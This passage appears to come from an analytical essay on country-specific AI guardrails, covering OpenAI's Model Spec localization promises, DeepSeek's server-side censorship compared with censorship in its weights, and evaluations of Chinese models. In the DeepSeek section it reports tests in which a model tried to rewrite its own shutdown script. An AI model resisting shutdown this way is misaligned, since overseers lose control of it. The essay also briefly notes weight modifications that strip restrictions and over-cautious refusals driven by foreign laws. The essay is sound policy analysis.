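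Mistaken blocks therefore mostly affect people with a legitimate interest in the subject, such as students, journalists, lawyers and worried travellers. If the company sends a notice with every block, it will tell thousands of people that a lawful question was illegal. Its records will also link them to a banned subject, and a government could demand those records. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a model's training.

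### What OpenAI allows to vary by country

OpenAI's February 2026 statement on localization lets "language or tone" and cultural norms vary by country, but not the substance or balance of facts. On this reading, the assistant could recommend D in one country and F in another, because neither recommendation is a statement of fact. But it could not tell families in Country B that patients never want to know.

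OpenAI's red-line principles apply wherever its models run, including in products for governments. They rule out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation, or "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI also holds that ChatGPT users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

The Model Spec's exception for legal compliance could be large. If a country bans criticism of its rulers, a company that enforces the ban arguably helps erode civic participation. The text attaches the exception to the rule on localization, not to the red line on civic participation, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the exception or the red line would prevail.

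OpenAI's promise to notify users became more specific. The October 2025 Model Spec committed the company to "further transparency" when it significantly adapts behaviour because of local laws, especially where human rights are at stake. Under the February statement, each affected response will include a notice giving the type of information removed and the reason, without revealing the content. OpenAI also promises to mark anything added, which would cover cases where a government requires an official statement alongside an answer instead of a deletion. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and ChatGPT tells a user who asks about gay rights that the request violates the law there. OpenAI hasn't said what it would do if a government banned the notice too.

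OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a promise never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. As worded, the promise rules out a hidden instruction to praise a monarchy but not a filter that deletes criticism of one. A filter isn't a system message, and the document says the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product. For filters, users depend on the February promise of a notice.

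These additional promises cover ChatGPT but not products that other firms build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI encourages those firms to follow the same principles but doesn't require it, reasoning that users can always turn to ChatGPT for a transparent experience. That does little to help people in countries where ChatGPT isn't available, or the travel agency's customers, who may not know whose model they are using. Objectivity is also a default that a firm can override with an explicit instruction, so a ministry could give its chatbot a point of view as long as it stayed within the red lines and OpenAI's usage policies.

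### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI replaced this version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red-line principles unchanged. The exception for legal compliance is part of those principles, so it presumably still applies.

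Mowshowitz found that the document's explanation of its highest tier of rules, which no user or developer can override, now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of applicable laws, and less on physical harm. A model that gives more attention to applicable laws has to work out whose laws apply, often without knowing where the user is. If it guesses too cautiously, it could refuse to help with an Australian's flyer because of a Thai law, even without a country-based filter.

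According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version of the Model Spec adds principles on social norms and on the use of context such as memories and earlier conversations. Under these principles, users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization, and the model should explain fully and accurately how it used context if they ask. If OpenAI applies this to location as well, a user could ask whether being in Thailand changed the answer. The model could describe an instruction it had received, but it might have no information about a filter applied after it wrote the answer.

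All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind changes to the text and partly because models generalize in unintended ways. Outsiders could check whether ChatGPT gives the promised notices by sending it the same questions from connections in several countries. If content is consistently missing in one country, a notice should appear there.

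### DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model offers the best-documented comparison between restrictions applied by a filter and those in a model's weights, because people can use it through the company's app or download it and run it themselves. Fortune (2025) reported in January of that year that subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre were off limits on the app and website.

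*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filtering software on DeepSeek's servers that monitors prompts and answers, and interrupts or overwrites replies on sensitive subjects. This software can't affect a copy of the model running on someone else's computer, so any restriction that remains there must come from the weights.

Much of it remained. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected subjects from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, then gathered related questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. To exclude ordinary safety refusals, they dropped every question that any of three other models flagged as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030.

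R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases. In the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of them. The total doesn't show how often R1 censors questions about China, because the researchers selected questions that triggered the behaviour. They also found that an OpenAI model censored about 83% of an earlier public collection of "sensitive" China prompts, mainly because many of those prompts were harmful in themselves. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake ordinary safety training for political censorship.

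Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers on 646 politically sensitive prompts and found evidence that the model suppressed information. Naseh's team identified censorship by the absence of reasoning, so their method would miss cases where the model reasoned about a subject and then left part of it out of the answer.

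The restrictions in R1's weights apply wherever people run the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* also reports that independent groups have modified the public weights so that the model answers the sensitive questions and keeps most of its other abilities. So people can avoid a restriction in downloadable weights, but only if they have the skill to modify the model or know that a modified version exists.

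DeepSeek still offers its models both as an online service and as downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a policy the company published on 3 December requires separate approvals for each. Downloaded models don't come with the provider's guardrails. The article gives a rare measurement of how much those guardrails matter, though for a safety problem rather than a national norm. In tests by the consultancy Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

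### Other Chinese models

Evidence is harder to interpret when researchers can reach a model only over the internet. *Six misconceptions about large language models* warns that outsiders can't see where a closed model ends and its filters begin. The form of a failure sometimes points to a filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models answer questions about Taiwan and found that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned server errors on sensitive prompts. A model that declines a question normally writes a refusal, so an error code suggests that a filter stopped the prompt before it reached the model. The study notes that its tests can't fully separate such filters from what the weights contain.

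Differences between languages are more ambiguous evidence of a filter. An evaluation by the US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. Either training on Chinese text or a filter that looks for Chinese words could cause this. Neither would work as a rule for one country, because it would affect someone writing in Chinese from Vancouver but not someone writing in English from Shanghai.

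Chinese models also differ from one another. A separate NIST evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American ones. But Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models from several countries hundreds of questions and found that some Chinese ones openly criticized the government. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and pointed to extensive documentation. Chinese regulation evidently doesn't force every developer to build the same political line into the weights, at least in the versions foreigners can use.

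Changing only the location of the connection would be a better test for closed models. A request's location doesn't reach the weights unless it is added to the input. If a model repeatedly answers a question sent from Melbourne but refuses the same question sent from Bangkok, the cause must be a filter, an added instruction or a location note in the input. If it refuses in both places, the cause could be the weights or a filter that applies worldwide. The Oversight Board's audit used a single connection, so it couldn't make this comparison.

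### The case for guardrails

The main argument for guardrails is that they can keep a restriction within the country that demands it. A student in Brazil who downloads DeepSeek's R1 receives answers shaped by Chinese political requirements, and so may the customers of any firm that builds on it. If DeepSeek had applied those restrictions only in its Chinese service, the student would have been unaffected. The Oversight Board similarly worries that the many companies, governments and international organizations that build on major models could spread restrictions without knowing it.

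Guardrails are also easy to remove. If a court strikes down a law, the company can delete the rule that enforced it the same day, whereas changing what a model has learned takes more training and testing. When ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions before it began to restore the earlier model.

If a company publishes its guardrail rules and notifies users, people can see the guardrails and object to them, which supporters consider an advantage. But companies can fail to do this, and a silent filter can be as hard to detect as a bias in the model's weights. It can also be harder to study than the weights of a model that anyone can download.

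### The case against them

The most serious objection to guardrails is that they make censorship easy. A regional version of the model needs local data, training and testing, and that work gives a company some reason to resist a government's request. A new filter rule might take an afternoon. Once the system works for one country, the company can no longer tell the next government that such a restriction isn't feasible.

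Albergotti is less worried, and expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media. Models behave unpredictably, users can get past their restrictions with the right prompts, and open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone. That will protect determined users, but most people use the default product, and a filter that misses 50 of every 1,000 banned requests would still block the other 950. Blocking that many may satisfy a government that mainly wants to keep a subject out of ordinary conversation.

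Supporters can reply that the strength of this objection depends on what the company would otherwise do. If it would defy the law and keep operating, the guardrail deprives users of information. If it would leave the country, the guardrail lets people there keep an assistant that is useful for nearly everything else. If it would train the restriction into the model for everyone, the guardrail limits the restriction to one country. The objection is therefore strongest where the company has enough bargaining power to refuse, and much weaker where the realistic alternative is a worldwide restriction.

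Guardrails also don't change the model's own norms. With a rule about terminal diagnoses, Country B's users get the advice they want on that question, but the model still follows Country A's norms when they ask about marriage, money or the care of elderly parents. The company can write more rules, but only for conflicts it has noticed, and people in a country that supplies little feedback will have trouble getting it to notice theirs.

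A guardrail's effects can spread beyond its own country through user feedback. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant answer F in Country B, users there give those replies hearts, and the company adds them to the training pool. If the pool records neither the user's country, as with Meta's hearts, nor the hidden instruction, the reward model learns to score F highly in general, and the next version of the assistant is more likely to answer F in Country A. To prevent this, the company would have to store the country and the instruction with each rating, or keep ratings of altered replies out of training.
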